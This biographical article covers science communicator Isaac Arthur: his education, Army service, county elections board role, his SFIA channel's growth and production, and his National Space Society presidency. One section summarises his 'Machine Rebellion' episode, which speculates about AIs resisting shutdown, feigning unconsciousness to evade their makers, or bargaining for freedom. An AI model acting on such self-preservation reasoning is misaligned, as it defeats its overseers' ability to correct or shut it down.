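# Isaac Arthur: his physics education, his YouTube channel and his work in space advocacy

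## Physics degree, Army service and county elections work

Isaac Arthur (born September 20, 1980) is an American science communicator who makes Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA), a YouTube channel and podcast about the long-term future of technology and civilization. He released the first episode in 2014, and the channel now has more than a million subscribers. Since March 2023 he has also been president of the National Space Society (NSS), a US non-profit that campaigns for people to live and work in space. Before starting the channel, he earned a physics degree at Kent State University in Ohio, began graduate study and spent seven years in the US Army. Since 2015 he has served on the board that runs elections in Ashtabula County, in Ohio's northeastern corner.

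Nearly all public information about Arthur's life before 2014 comes from short biographies, such as those in conference programmes and podcast episode descriptions. Several share whole sentences, so they were not written independently and their agreement is weak evidence. Kent State has published its own account of his degree, and state officials and the local newspaper have reported independently on his elections work. There is little about his Army service or graduate study beyond what Arthur has published himself.

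### Kent State and the Air Force internship

Arthur grew up in northeast Ohio and left public school at 12, according to the current Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur website. An older version of the site adds that he was in ninth grade, which would put him about two years ahead of his classmates. At 16 he earned a GED, a high-school equivalency certificate. These details of his schooling come from his own account.

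Kent State University's *Isaac Arthur, ’01*, a profile from November 2023, says he entered the university's Ashtabula campus at 16, moved to the main campus in Kent two years later and graduated at 20. The physics department gave him a copy of Richard Feynman's introductory physics lectures for graduating highest in his class. The profile is partly publicity, but Kent State holds the degree records and lists him under 2001, so the degree and its date are reliable. The phrase "top of his class", which appears in most of his biographies, is vaguer. The gift came from the physics department, which suggests that the class was that year's physics graduates and not the whole university.

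The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gives a different year in its advisory-board biography, *Isaac Arthur*: he "at 20 graduated in 2003". Arthur turned 22 in September 2002, so the age and the year cannot both be right. He joined the Army in 2003, and the writer most likely confused the year he graduated with the year he enlisted.

As a young man, Arthur did research at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, near Dayton. His biographies date and describe this work differently. SFIA's current site describes him as a research intern there during his undergraduate studies, while the older version places the internship "before beginning grad school". *Issac Arthur* [sic], a guest biography from the late-night radio show Coast to Coast AM, states that he "worked as a civilian researcher" at the institute but gives no date.

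The two versions on Arthur's own site are compatible, since an internship in the middle of a bachelor's degree also comes before graduate school. "Civilian researcher" sounds grander but could describe the same internship, because he was doing research and had not yet joined the Army. The radio biography uses the phrase straight after his service in Iraq, so a reader could easily think he held the post as a veteran. The same wording appears in Fade to Black (2019), the notes to another talk show, and in the National Space Society's *Isaac Arthur*, a speaker biography for its annual conference. Because all three repeat one description, they don't confirm it independently. None of these biographies names a project, a supervisor or the length of his stay, so the internship is best treated as self-reported. His current site gives the clearest date.

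After the degree, he stayed at Kent State for graduate study in biophysics. He left for the Army in 2003, which allowed about two years of study, slightly less than the "few years of grad school" in the Lifeboat Foundation biography. Neither Arthur's site nor the society credits him with a master's degree or a doctorate, and the bachelor's degree is the highest qualification on record.

In an interview accompanying Kent State University's profile of him, Arthur said the part of college that most formed him was the mentors and "study-buddies" in the physics department, who kept him challenged and turned an early enthusiasm into a lasting one. His favourite memory was of hosting board game nights in Leebrick Hall as a resident assistant, a student who looks after a dormitory floor. He also credited his college years with giving him "willpower, patience, critical thinking and mental endurance",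 which he called life-saving during his time in the Iraq War and useful in much that he did afterward, though he gave no specific examples.

### Seven years in the Army

Arthur joined the Army at 23, according to the older version of his site, which, given his September birthday, puts his enlistment in the last months of 2003. He served until 2010, including a deployment to Iraq from 2005 to 2007 and a long stretch in Germany.

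Biographies of Arthur give different lengths for his time in Germany. The older site said that he served for seven years and also that he was "stationed to Germany for 13 years". The second figure is an error, since it is longer than his whole service. *Discussing Science and the Future with Isaac Arthur* (2023), a podcast page, repeats the sentence word for word. In December 2025 Everyday Spacer, an online show about taking part in space exploration, said he served "from 2003-2010, including deployment to Iraq and three years stationed in Germany". Three years would fit, but this is another guest biography and doesn't settle the question. SFIA's current site mentions only an "extended assignment in Germany" and gives no length.

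The same site describes him as a combat veteran. Neither it nor the university's profile gives his rank, unit or job, and the National Space Society's *Isaac Arthur Biography* mentions only that he served in the Army during the Iraq war. The university and the society both treat him as a veteran, and no one seems to dispute it. Still, the dates and postings appear only in biographies that Arthur wrote or very probably supplied.

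### The Ashtabula County Board of Elections

Arthur went home to Ashtabula after the Army and became involved in local politics. Jon Husted, then Ohio's Secretary of State, announced Arthur's appointment to the Ashtabula County Board of Elections on October 26, 2015, when SFIA was about a year old.

Each of Ohio's 88 counties has a board of elections with four members, two from each major party. The Secretary of State appoints the members, so Arthur holds his office by appointment rather than election. According to Informing Democracy's *Board of Elections*, the county executive committee of the party entitled to a seat may recommend someone, and the Secretary must appoint that person unless there is reason to think he or she would not be competent. Candidates must be qualified voters of the county, and new members have six months to complete the state's training in election rules and law.

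Arthur's October appointment was to finish another member's term, because regular terms begin on March 1 under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3501.06*. That September, Husted had also appointed a member in Van Wert County, in western Ohio, to serve out a predecessor's unexpired term, according to The VW Independent's *Hoverman appointed to elections board* (2015).

This matters for a small puzzle about how long Arthur has served. The older site had him in his "fourth 4-year term". That cannot be literally true, because three complete four-year terms counted from October 2015 would not end until October 2027. The number four does work if it includes shorter terms. Ohio was then moving its appointments from even years to odd ones, and the Ohio Revised Code set out the change in steps:

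- two seats on each board came up in March 2016, for three years, and have come up every four years since March 2019;
- the other two came up in March 2017, for four years, and every four years after that.

If Arthur took over one of the 2016 seats, he served the remaining four months or so of that term, then a three-year term and a four-year term, and began his fourth term in March 2023. If he took over one of the 2017 seats, his fourth term began only in March 2025. The first is more likely, because the older site already listed him as in his fourth term when SFIA had a little over 700,000 subscribers, around the end of 2023. In that case, his present term ends at the end of February 2027. This is an inference from the statute, and it assumes that whoever wrote the biography counted his terms correctly. SFIA's current site omits "4-year" and refers only to a fourth term.

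The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3501.11* makes the board responsible for drawing precincts, choosing polling places, buying voting equipment, printing ballots and keeping the register of voters. Its members check the petitions that put candidates and local questions on the ballot. After the vote, they conduct the canvass, the official tally of the returns, and issue certificates to the winners. They can investigate irregularities, subpoena witnesses and take evidence under oath, and they report the facts to the county prosecutor or the Secretary of State. Before each presidential primary and each general election in an even-numbered year, they must send the Secretary a written plan covering matters such as poll-worker recruitment, security and what to do if something goes wrong.

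They decide all this by majority vote. On a board of two Democrats and two Republicans, that takes three votes, so neither party can approve anything without at least one vote from the other. If the board deadlocks, the question goes within 14 days to the Secretary of State, whose decision is final.

In one case from October 2023, the elections board faced a challenge to the county prosecuting attorney's right to vote in the county. The prosecutor would normally have advised the board, but she had a conflict of interest because the complaint was about her. The board asked for outside counsel, and in *Resolution No. 2023-501* (2023) the Ashtabula County Board of Commissioners agreed to seek a court's permission to hire a lawyer for no more than $6,000. The resolution does not mention Arthur, who was a member of the elections board by then, and his part in the matter is not on record.

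Arthur has chaired the board for at least part of his time there. In August 2018 the Star Beacon, Ashtabula's newspaper, quoted him as chairman, apparently about security: "We're going from a secured police station to Fort Knox." The older site said he had served "twice as chairman", and both the current site and Everyday Spacer's December 2025 biography call him chairman. The dates of each period are less clear.

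The chair is a modest position. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code Title XXXV. Elections § 3501.09*, the board first picks its director, who manages the office, and then chooses a chairman from the opposing party, which leaves two candidates. If the members cannot agree on the first ballot, the job goes to the candidate with less time left to serve. The chairman presides at meetings but cannot break ties, which go to the Secretary of State.

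The division of labour between board and director helps explain how Arthur could hold the post and still produce a weekly show. The director and staff handle daily business at the board's office in Jefferson, the county seat, while the four members supervise and vote. In SFIA's earlier years the board was still his day job, and the videos took up most of his free time. Kent State University now describes the channel as a hobby that became a full-time career, and according to the National Space Society's biography, he does the elections work "when not working on his show".

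## How the channel began and grew

Published starting dates for Arthur's channel differ because his YouTube account is about two years older than his show. The National Space Society wrote in a March 2020 award announcement that he began the channel in 2012 and started making science videos for it in 2014. Arthur's own site gives only 2014, the year of the first episode.

He explained the overlap in a November 2023 podcast interview, Build The Future's *#75*. Arthur told the host, Cameron Wiese, that he usually says he founded the channel, but that it was really just the account attached to his Gmail address. He had used it for local election information, such as which tax levies would be on the ballot, and for photographs of raccoons that came to his porch, all of which he later deleted. Mike Reddy likewise wrote in *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, a short review for the magazine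 Luckbox, that the channel once only stored home videos. So the account probably opened in 2012, though only the society gives that date, and SFIA itself began in 2014.

Arthur said he posted the election notices because he was on the county elections board, but he joined the board only in October 2015, about a year after his first science video. He may have posted notices earlier as a private citizen, or he may have posted both notices and science episodes for a while.

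### A video for science fiction writers

After leaving his doctorate unfinished and later leaving the Army, Arthur missed science but didn't want to go back to university or become a professor. He told Wiese that he spent time on online forums where science fiction writers checked whether their ideas were realistic. He kept telling them that a story doesn't have to take place on a planet, least of all a planet with one village on it, because physics allows so many other settings. Tired of repeating himself, he decided to explain this in something like a PowerPoint presentation, upload it to YouTube and send people the link.

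Arthur remembered the video's title as "Megastructures in Science Fiction and Science". It showed pictures of megastructures, enormous artificial objects such as space habitats, and explained each one. He had no series in mind. When YouTube notified him that he had a subscriber, he had to work out what a subscriber was, since he had never subscribed to anything himself.

Arthur's first video is sometimes dated to September 2014, which fits his account. He made the second, about how realistic aliens are, a few months later, after a conversation on New Year's Eve. It drew a couple of hundred views, which seemed like a lot to him at the time, and he kept making videos.

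By spring 2016 he was releasing videos at least weekly. *All Seasons*, an episode list on the television database TheTVDB, has one new video on April 1 and two on April 8. One of the April 8 videos was the seventh in a series on megastructures. The other was a remake of an earlier video on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations. The original may well have been that second video from the winter of 2014–15.

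### Subscribers and episodes

The channel's growth is easiest to follow through subscriber counts with a firm date. The earliest is in Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur's *SFIA 250,000 Subscriber Special* (2018), a page for an episode about how he makes the show and how viewers could start their own. The most recent exact count is from a copy of Arthur's channel page stored in April 2026. The last column gives the average gain per year since the row above.

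| Date | Subscribers | Episodes or videos | Source | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 250,000 | not given | Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur | – |
| March 2020 | over 465,000 | "hundreds" of videos | National Space Society | about 120,000 |
| March 2023 | 730,000 | over 500 videos | National Space Society | about 88,000 |
| November 2023 | 767,000 | more than 600 videos | Kent State University | about 49,000 |
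| April 2026 | 1.02 million | not given | Arthur's channel page | about 107,000 |

The 2023 dip is probably overstated, because it rests on two figures nine months apart and the university may have collected its number some weeks before publishing it. Without that row, the channel gained about 93,000 subscribers a year between March 2023 and April 2026, close to the rate of the three years before. Growth has been roughly steady since 2020, at around 90,000 a year, after a faster period in 2018 and 2019. The percentage growth rate has slowed because the audience is larger. As of August 2026, the National Space Society credited the show with "over a million subscribers" and more than 800 episodes.

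Several undated biographies give figures for the channel's earlier years. The Lifeboat Foundation listed 294,000 subscribers and more than 150 videos. Reddy counted 415,000 subscribers, a little over 200 episodes and nearly 50 million views, or just under 250,000 views per episode. A National Space Society *Speaker Biography* for a 2020 meeting listed half a million subscribers and 250 episodes.

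Episode counts are harder to compare than subscriber counts because some sources include everything on the channel and others include only part of it. In March 2023 the society counted over 500 videos, but a biography on its website from about the same time listed over 700,000 subscribers and "over 400 episodes".

Most of the gap comes from how Arthur numbers his episodes. My Podcast Data's *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, a listing of the show's notes, dates episode 358 to September 1, 2022 and episode 475 to November 28, 2024, an increase of 117 in 117 weeks, or one for every Thursday. Extra episodes, usually released on Sundays, take the preceding Thursday's number plus a letter, so the July 28, 2024 episode is 457a. When Kent State published its figure of more than 600 videos, on November 30, 2023, the numbering had reached only 423.

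At one numbered episode a week, the main series would have reached only about 565 by August 2026, so the current figure of 800 must include extras. Arthur's current site gives the clearest statement of the total, distinguishing "over 800 long-form episodes" from "roughly a thousand videos overall".

### From hobby to full-time work

Arthur told Wiese that the channel went from a hobby to "an all-consuming passion" and then to a job, but he did not say when. His day job was still at the elections board when he made a special episode for his first 100,000 subscribers. By July 2019, when the channel had more than 300,000 subscribers, Fade to Black introduced him as someone who chaired the board "when not working on his channel". This suggests the channel had become his main occupation, although a guest biography is weak evidence of a career change.

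The channel's first recorded source of money was its viewers. On the pages for some early episodes, Arthur asked for support through Patreon, a website where fans pledge regular payments to creators. An archive of these pages from Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur includes *Weather Control and Geoengineering* and the eighth megastructures episode. The seventh came out in April 2016, so the appeals probably date from about that year, unless he added the links later. By May 2018 he was also selling merchandise.

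Sponsors came to play a large part in the channel. The show notes that My Podcast Data collected from 2022 to 2024 usually open with an offer from one company. These companies include the online course provider Brilliant, the audiobook seller Audible, NordVPN, Raycon and Henson Shaving. The offer is typically a discount or free trial, with a web address or code that contains Arthur's name so that the sponsor can count the customers who come from an episode. In December 2023 he used the same space for a charity, telling listeners how to claim a matching donation through GiveWell.

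He also publishes on Nebula, a subscription streaming service built by video creators. In September 2022 he was promoting it as free with a subscription to another service, Curiosity Stream. By 2024 he was selling Nebula directly, at 40 percent off an annual subscription or $300 for a lifetime one. He was also making videos only for Nebula, on subjects including vaults for preserving a planet's records and the use of local materials in space. His main episodes remain free on YouTube.

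In March 2026 the podcast feed, as displayed by the web feed reader Pipes, linked to Nebula, Patreon, a similar service called SubscribeStar, paid membership of the YouTube channel and a merchandise shop. Neither Arthur's site nor his show notes give an income figure, so it isn't clear whether viewers or sponsors contribute more. Because it has several sources of income, the show doesn't depend on a single company.

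### The audio podcast

Many episodes work without pictures, and Arthur offered them as audio early on. The archive with the first Patreon links also directs listeners to the audio-sharing site SoundCloud, where they could stream or download an episode.

Apple's page for Arthur's podcast, *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, lists it as active from 2017, while a June 2026 entry in the Play Podcasts directory gives 2019 as its start. The earlier date is more likely, because a directory can miss a show's first years if it starts tracking late or if old episodes drop out of the feed. Reddy found the podcast on Apple Podcasts and Stitcher, and Arthur's older site listed iTunes, Audible, Amazon and Spotify.

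Arthur uploads each recent podcast episode twice, once in full and once as "Narration Only". This is the main reason the podcast has more entries (about 1,100 on Apple's page and 1,202 in the Play Podcasts directory) than the 800 episodes on YouTube. If he had always done this, the 1,202 entries would be about 600 separate episodes.

The same directory lists 219 entries for 2025, the busiest year, and 96 for 2026 up to early June. Halving these counts gives about two episodes a week, each typically around half an hour long. When the Lifeboat Foundation wrote its biography of him, Arthur was releasing one a week. The channel gained subscribers faster in 2018 and 2019 than it does now, even though he now releases twice as many episodes. The extra episodes do give existing viewers more to watch and Arthur more to offer sponsors.

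### What drew the audience

Arthur's own explanation is mostly that he chooses subjects he cares about. He advised Wiese's listeners not to set out to become a famous YouTuber, writer or musician, but to find something they enjoy showing other people and get very good at it. He takes requests when enough viewers ask, but he usually makes an episode only if he wants to, because otherwise "it doesn't come out as well". His episode on colonizing the Sun was possibly his favourite to make. He had already covered colonies on Venus, Titan and comets when a viewer jokingly suggested the Sun as the next step, and he worked out how it might be done.

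That episode also illustrates his rule against clickbait, meaning titles that promise more than a video delivers. An SFIA episode has to be about exactly what its title says, however far-fetched it sounds. Reddy independently noted the same quality, writing that viewers know from each title what they are getting. He thought most people would choose single episodes that interested them, as they might pick a TED talk, rather than work through the whole library. This matters for a channel with hundreds of half-hour videos, since a newcomer can start anywhere and an old episode can still bring in viewers.

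Reddy also praised Arthur for making difficult ideas approachable without "dumbing down". According to Kent State University's profile, Arthur's approach is to respect people's intelligence and find a way to make them care about the subject. As the channel grew, he realized that a large community already wanted material that combined science with science fiction. He told Wiese that a few people write to him each week to say they have just graduated in a field they chose after watching his episodes.

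The National Space Society offered another reason when it announced his election as president in 2023. It said that some of his most popular videos had grown out of its projects, such as its Roadmap to Space Settlement. The society had an interest in saying so and gave no viewing figures.

These explanations fit the show, but little evidence supports them beyond the opinions of Arthur and people who like his work. Plenty of YouTubers care about their subjects and choose honest titles without reaching a million subscribers. Timing probably helped too. Arthur told Wiese that YouTube was already fairly crowded when he started but that a newcomer "could still break out", whereas by 2023 breaking out took a very innovative idea.

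## How episodes are made, arranged in series and staffed

An episode of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA) is an essay of about half an hour that Arthur narrates over pictures, animation and music. He explained how he makes episodes in a special marking 250,000 subscribers, released on a Saturday in May 2018 instead of the usual Thursday. The episode credits show who did the writing, editing and artwork, and how much that has changed since 2017.

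### Choosing a subject

Arthur mostly picks subjects he wants to cover. SFIA's one standing rule, stated in its YouTube description, is to try to keep everything "inside the bounds of known science or major theories".

In practice this rule restricts the physics much more than the engineering. A structure can need more material than a planet contains, or take thousands of years to build, provided no known law forbids it. Because the rule includes "major theories", episodes can also cover things nobody has observed. In February 2026, for example, Arthur released an episode on building and navigating wormholes, which are shortcuts through space that Einstein's general relativity allows in theory. A month later he covered crystal organisms with a chemistry based on boron instead of carbon.

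Deciding what is plausible is still a judgement, as Arthur has said. On the older version of the Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur website, the team limited speculation to what it believed was "in the realm of realistic possibility". The current site puts more weight on how something "might actually be achieved" and on its effects on government, culture and the economy. That leaves room for episodes with hardly any physics. In March 2026, Arthur asked what people would still trade illegally if everyone's material needs were met, and what would happen if AI ran the whole economy.

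Arthur also uses science fiction as a source of examples to test, as in a late 2017 episode on robots and AI turning against people.

### An example: "Machine Rebellion"

Arthur released the episode on November 30, 2017, and a science fiction blog later reposted the narration as *Machine rebellion* (2021). The episode opens with a one-line joke about the good, the bad and the ugly. Arthur then traces the idea of rebellious creations back at least to *Frankenstein* and tells viewers that he will work from films and books, since only fiction has examples. This leads into a promotion for his sponsor, Audible. The film *Blade Runner* had just had a sequel, and the novel it was based on was the channel's book of the month.

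Before discussing any case, Arthur asks why stories about machines turning on people are so common. One reason he gives is that human history is full of people giving orders under threat and of others rising up against them. The other is that we can easily imagine building smart machines because we know we would be tempted to. He adds that fictional machines nearly always turn on people by accident, which he doubts would happen because the researchers involved would know all the stories. He compares their missing an emerging AI to Bigfoot walking unnoticed around a convention of Bigfoot enthusiasts.

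The longest part of the episode is about Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, which launches nuclear missiles when its operators try to shut it off. Arthur first argues that this plan should fail, because a missile takes much longer to arrive than an off switch takes to work, even if two people have to turn separate keys.

He then asks the audience to imagine waking up as a new machine mind with access to Wikipedia. He reasons that because the machine knows its makers can build intelligence, it has to assume they can also fake everything it sees. Security that looks weak may be a test. The machine can attack, pretend not to be conscious while it learns more, or start negotiating. He considers attacking the riskiest option for a machine that wants above all to survive.

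Arthur next answers the objection that humans will always pose some danger, so a logical machine should kill them if it can do so easily. He replies that the machine can't be sure who else is watching. Its makers might be observing it from outside a simulation, or older alien intelligences might object to genocide, a possibility he connects to the Fermi paradox, another of the channel's regular subjects. He also argues that the machine would do better to invent something valuable, such as a fusion reactor, and trade the blueprints for its freedom.

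All of this assumes a superintelligent machine that cares most about staying alive. Arthur points out the first assumption himself, and the remaining cases relax both:

- Mining robots need not be very clever or want freedom. If their main drive is to find ore, they might demand a better site or defect to a company that has one.
- The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up using the whole galaxy, people included, as raw material. It wants to survive only so that it can make more paperclips.
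- Robots like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, built to serve and protect people, might "rebel" by protecting them against their will. They might also redefine "human" so that it includes themselves.
- The computer system in the 2013 film *Elysium* is not conscious at all. In the film, the hero reprograms it to treat the poor as citizens. Arthur reverses the ending and has someone reprogram it to shut a large part of humanity out.

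He doesn't explain the title until he discusses *Elysium*, well into the episode. He chose "machine" over "AI" because a rebellion of this kind needs no mind behind it. He also introduces other distinctions when an example needs them. Just before the paperclips, for instance, he separates three ways of making an AI (letting it teach itself, programming it completely, or copying a human mind) and compares them to red, green and blue light, which people usually mix.

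Near the end, he discusses machines that simply dislike their work and want to leave. He says it is hard to tell slavery from using a toaster "when your toaster is having conversations with you". He thinks the best of these stories are about what it means to be human, and that the definition may need to expand as the technology gets closer.

The structure of his recent episodes is easier to see because he now publishes a list of timed chapters with many of them. In *AI Alignment*, Arthur (2025) asked whether people can build AI that serves humanity. After an introduction of about a minute and a half, he spent a chapter defining "alignment", then covered why it matters, degrees of control over AI, approaches to alignment and their difficulties, and finally politics and possible futures. He defined the main term near the start, whereas in the 2017 episode he had introduced terms one by one.

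The advertising also has a regular place. In that episode and four from early 2026 with chapter lists, Arthur pauses between 17 and 25 minutes in to promote Nebula or one of its shows, then returns to the subject after a minute or a minute and a half.

### Writing, editing, pictures and sound

The credits for SFIA's *Machine Rebellion* (2017) list 16 script editors and 11 people on the graphics team, with Edward Nardella in both groups. Jakub Grygier made the cover art, bringing the total to 27 people besides Arthur. The soundtrack used nine pieces by seven musicians. With 16 editors on one script, the editing was probably closer to a group review than to the work of a single professional editor.

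Five years later the group was much smaller. Arthur and Logan Smith shared the writing credit for *Staying Sane in Space* (2022) and worked with four editors. Jeremy Jozwik was the only graphics artist, and Grygier again made the cover. The music came from Epidemic Sound, which licenses tracks to video makers.

By the alignment episode of October 2025, Arthur was the only person credited with making the show. He wrote, produced and narrated it, using stock pictures and video from Getty Images and music from Stellardrone, Chris Zabriskie and Epidemic Sound.

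The podcast feed copied by Pipes has full credits for 12 episodes released between February 12 and March 19, 2026. Arthur narrated all 12 and wrote 11 of them alone; he wrote the other, "Fleet Unity", with Matt Kosub. Three episodes had named editors: Charles Slatkin on one, Lukas Konecny on another, and Konecny and Alex Shenderov on the third. Four had named graphics artists, and all 12 used Getty's library.

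"Editor" may not always mean the same job, since the 2017 credit was for script editing but the later ones are just for editing, which could mean work on the video. Some people have stayed a long time. Jozwik worked on the graphics in 2017, 2022 and 2026, and Sergio Botero was on the 2017 team and contributed to "Fleet Unity".

Arthur hasn't publicly explained why the credits shrank. Stock footage and licensed music probably account for much of the change, since they let one person finish an episode without commissioning anything. Getting 16 people to review every script would also have been hard at two episodes a week. Some helpers may now go uncredited.

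The older version of SFIA's website gave a much bigger number, "over 100 members from around the globe". This counted everyone who made or supported the channel, not the crew of a single episode. It included writers, editors, graphic and audio artists, and the moderators of its online communities, and the site did not separate paid workers from volunteers. The current site no longer gives a number. It describes a production team that writes and edits scripts, creates media and develops ideas, but it does not name the members and its list reads only "Coming soon".

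### Release days, length and livestreams

Arthur used to release an episode every Thursday, with extras on Sundays, but the Sunday episodes are now just as regular. Of the 13 most recent episodes in the feed that Pipes copied in March 2026, six came out on a Thursday and six on a Sunday, all at 9 a.m. Ohio time. The other, the boron episode, came out on a Tuesday at 2 p.m. Another Tuesday episode, "The End of Science", followed on March 31, so Arthur now sometimes releases a third episode in a week.

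The Lifeboat Foundation put the usual episode length at around thirty minutes, and this has barely changed. SFIA's podcast listing, *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur*, gives 28 to 35 minutes for full episodes in the second half of October 2025. Its listing for the following spring has ordinary episodes of 26 to 34 minutes. An episode from August 20, 2026, about who shapes a new society, ran slightly longer, at 38 minutes.

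Some of Arthur's releases are very long and appear to be compilations. SFIA's August 2026 listing includes one on space habitats that lasts more than four and a half hours. Another, from March 2026, is listed as 222 hours long, which is almost certainly a mistake for 222 minutes, or about three hours and 40 minutes.

Livestreams are a separate format. In January 2019 Arthur was hosting one a month, and the one on Sunday, January 20, lasted at least 52 minutes.

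### The main series

Arthur groups his episodes loosely into series. These are the main ones:

- Megastructures grew out of his first video and covers designs such as rotating space habitats and swarms of solar collectors around a star.
- Fermi Paradox examines proposed answers to the paradox one at a time. In October 2025 he added an episode on forbidden zones.
- Upward Bound is about getting off Earth, especially by means other than ordinary rockets, such as space elevators and launch loops.
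- Outward Bound is about where to go next and how to live there. It has a recurring character, the traveler, who appears across the series.
- Alien Civilizations considers what intelligent aliens might be like and how they might behave.
- Post-Scarcity Civilizations asks how people would live once technology made most goods plentiful.
- Civilizations at the End of Time looks at how intelligent life might survive after the stars have burned out.
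- Cyborgs, Androids, Transhumanism & AI deals with altering human bodies and minds and with building artificial ones.

The Lifeboat Foundation lists several more series, including Generation Ships & Interstellar Colonization, Futuristic Weapons, and Cosmology. The crew of a generation ship live and die on board, and their descendants complete the journey.

The boundaries between series are not strict. A March 2026 episode on colonizing brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine as ordinary stars do, has a chapter on megastructures. "Big Alien Theory", from February 2026, covers whether alien intelligence might evolve at gigantic scales and whether size alone could keep it silent, so it would fit equally well under aliens or the Fermi paradox. The overlap hardly matters to viewers, because the series are mainly a way to find more on a subject they already like.

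### Collaborations and consulting

Arthur has worked with several other people who explain science online. One of the earliest was Fraser Cain, publisher of the space news site Universe Today. The site has an author page for Arthur, and in November 2016 it ran an article on colonizing the outer Solar System that came out of their collaboration. Arthur was also Cain's guest on a live question-and-answer show in April 2018. In January 2018, the astrophysicist Paul Sutter released the second part of "The Compendium of Doom" as a joint project with Arthur.

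The older version of SFIA's website named John Michael Godier as a partner, alongside Cain. Godier writes science fiction, makes videos about future technology and alien life, and runs the interview channel Event Horizon, so his interests are very close to Arthur's. The site did not list any episodes they had made together.

The Lifeboat Foundation also describes Arthur as an analyst and consultant for science fiction novels and games, and gives one example, HADES 9. Its list of the series on his channel includes HADES 9 and worldbuilding (inventing a consistent fictional setting). His current biography from Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur adds consulting on "long-term technology projects" but names no clients. His consulting on fiction resembles what he did on writers' forums before the channel existed.

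## Work for the National Space Society and other space advocacy

The National Space Society gave Arthur an award in 2020 and made him its president in 2023. It promotes space settlement and the use of space resources to improve life. The society was formed in March 1987, when the National Space Institute and the L5 Society merged. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun founded the National Space Institute in 1974 to promote public support for the American space programme. The L5 Society, founded in 1975, wanted to build the giant orbiting settlements that the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill had proposed. It was named after a stable point on the Moon's orbit where such a settlement could stay.

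Arthur's interests are closer to those of the L5 Society. O'Neill's settlements are rotating habitats, one of the main subjects of Arthur's megastructures series.

Much of the National Space Society's public work today concerns government policy and commercial spaceflight. In its *NSS Press Releases* from 2025 and early 2026, the society praised a bill that restored nearly all of NASA's funding and senators who backed the agency's science budget. It also congratulated SpaceX and Blue Origin on rocket flights. The society describes itself as non-partisan.

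### President and chief executive

Members of the National Space Society elect its board of directors, and the board elects the officers, according to the society's *NSS Leadership*. The officers are volunteers who serve two-year terms, according to its *NSS Executive Committee (Officers)*. Together they form the Executive Committee, which acts for the board between meetings.

Under the corporate policies that the National Space Society revised in January 2026, the chief executive officer, not the president, is in charge of strategy and oversees the chief operating officer, who handles daily business. Only those two, or someone they authorize, can normally sign contracts for the society.

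The same policies give the president much less to do. The president belongs to the Diversity Committee and automatically sits on the Board of Governors, an advisory body of well-known supporters. A new governor needs the agreement of four out of five named officers, one of whom is the president. Two vice presidents who deal with NASA and industry are also supposed to coordinate with the president, among others. Under the policies, the society should have a succession plan for key volunteers that emphasizes five offices, but the presidency isn't one of them. The society's bylaws may add other duties.

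In practice, the job is mostly to represent the society in public. The National Space Society's *NSS Town Hall July 18* (2024), an invitation to an online meeting with its leaders, described Arthur as "the public face of NSS" and said he provides "strategic guidance". He took questions at the meeting with Karlton Johnson, then chief executive, and Dale Skran, the chief operating officer.

Like Arthur, Johnson was a public face. Skran had used almost the same phrase about Johnson a few weeks earlier in the National Space Society's *Retired Air Force Colonel Karlton Johnson Named CEO*.

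### The Space Pioneer Award

The National Space Society first formally recognized Arthur in March 2020, when it announced that he had won its Space Pioneer Award for Education via Mass Media. It called his videos "effective and accurate" and easy for a wide audience to understand. It compared them to the work of science fiction author Robert Heinlein, who taught readers about space while entertaining them. It also noted that many of the videos supported its goals, including space settlement and space solar power (collecting sunlight in orbit and sending the energy to Earth).

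So the award was partly for good teaching and partly for being an ally. The society did not explain how it had checked the videos' accuracy. It also gave Space Pioneer Awards to several others that year, including the astronaut Peggy Whitson and the astronomer and writer Phil Plait.

Arthur was due to collect his trophy, a pewter globe of the Moon, on May 30, 2020, at the International Space Development Conference (ISDC) in Frisco, Texas. The National Space Society canceled the conference because of COVID-19 and said it would look into holding other activities later that year. Arthur and the society both date the award to 2020, but neither has said when or how he received the trophy.

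### Election and time in office

The society announced Arthur's election as president on March 10, 2023, with immediate effect. A later biography in the town hall invitation dates the election to April, which must be a mistake.

Arthur succeeded Michelle Hanlon as president. Hanlon is a space lawyer at the University of Mississippi and co-founder of the non-profit For All Moonkind. According to the National Space Society, she had been its executive vice president and led its International Committee before the board elected her president and Anita Gale chief executive in the same election.

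In her statement on Arthur's election, Gale welcomed him "to our organization", so he seems to have come from outside the leadership. She said that many of his subjects fitted the National Space Society's vision, and Johnson, then chair of the Board of Governors, praised him as a communicator. Arthur told the society that he hoped to focus on "recruitment and public awareness", so that young people who dreamed of going to space could find resources to help them. These aims suit a president with a large audience and little administrative power. It isn't clear whether recruitment has risen since.

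His announced two-year term would have ended in March 2025. There is no record of a re-election that year, but the society still quoted him as president on March 27, 2025, and has continued to do so.

The election calendar may explain this. The corporate policies call for an officers' election every two years, after the members vote for the board. Members voted in 2026, and one candidate, Stevan Akerley, listed his earlier time on the board as 2022–24 in the National Space Society's *2026 NSS Board Election Candidate Statements* (2026). Both dates suggest that elections fall in even-numbered years. If so, Arthur took office partway through a term and would have come up for re-election in 2024 and 2026, not 2025. This is an inference, since neither result is on record and it doesn't fit the two-year term in the original announcement.

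The society's biography of Arthur still listed him as president in August 2026. Johnson, who had become chief executive in May 2024 after Gale's death, left on November 30, 2026. In early December the chief executive's post was vacant and Arthur was still president. The corporate policies do not provide for the president to stand in for the chief executive.

### Speaking for the society

Most of what Arthur has said as president appears in press releases, usually as a sentence or two of support. Organizations often draft such statements for their leaders, so the quotations are better evidence of the society's position than of Arthur's own thinking.

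On March 27, 2025, the National Space Society welcomed Greg Autry's nomination as NASA's chief financial officer. Arthur called Autry "an outstanding choice" and said his experience in business and government would help NASA make the most of public money. Autry, a colleague of Arthur's, was the society's vice president of space development and had served on its board, as its release stated. The release also listed other people who had gone from the society to senior posts, including Lori Garver, a former NASA deputy administrator, and George Whitesides, now a member of Congress.

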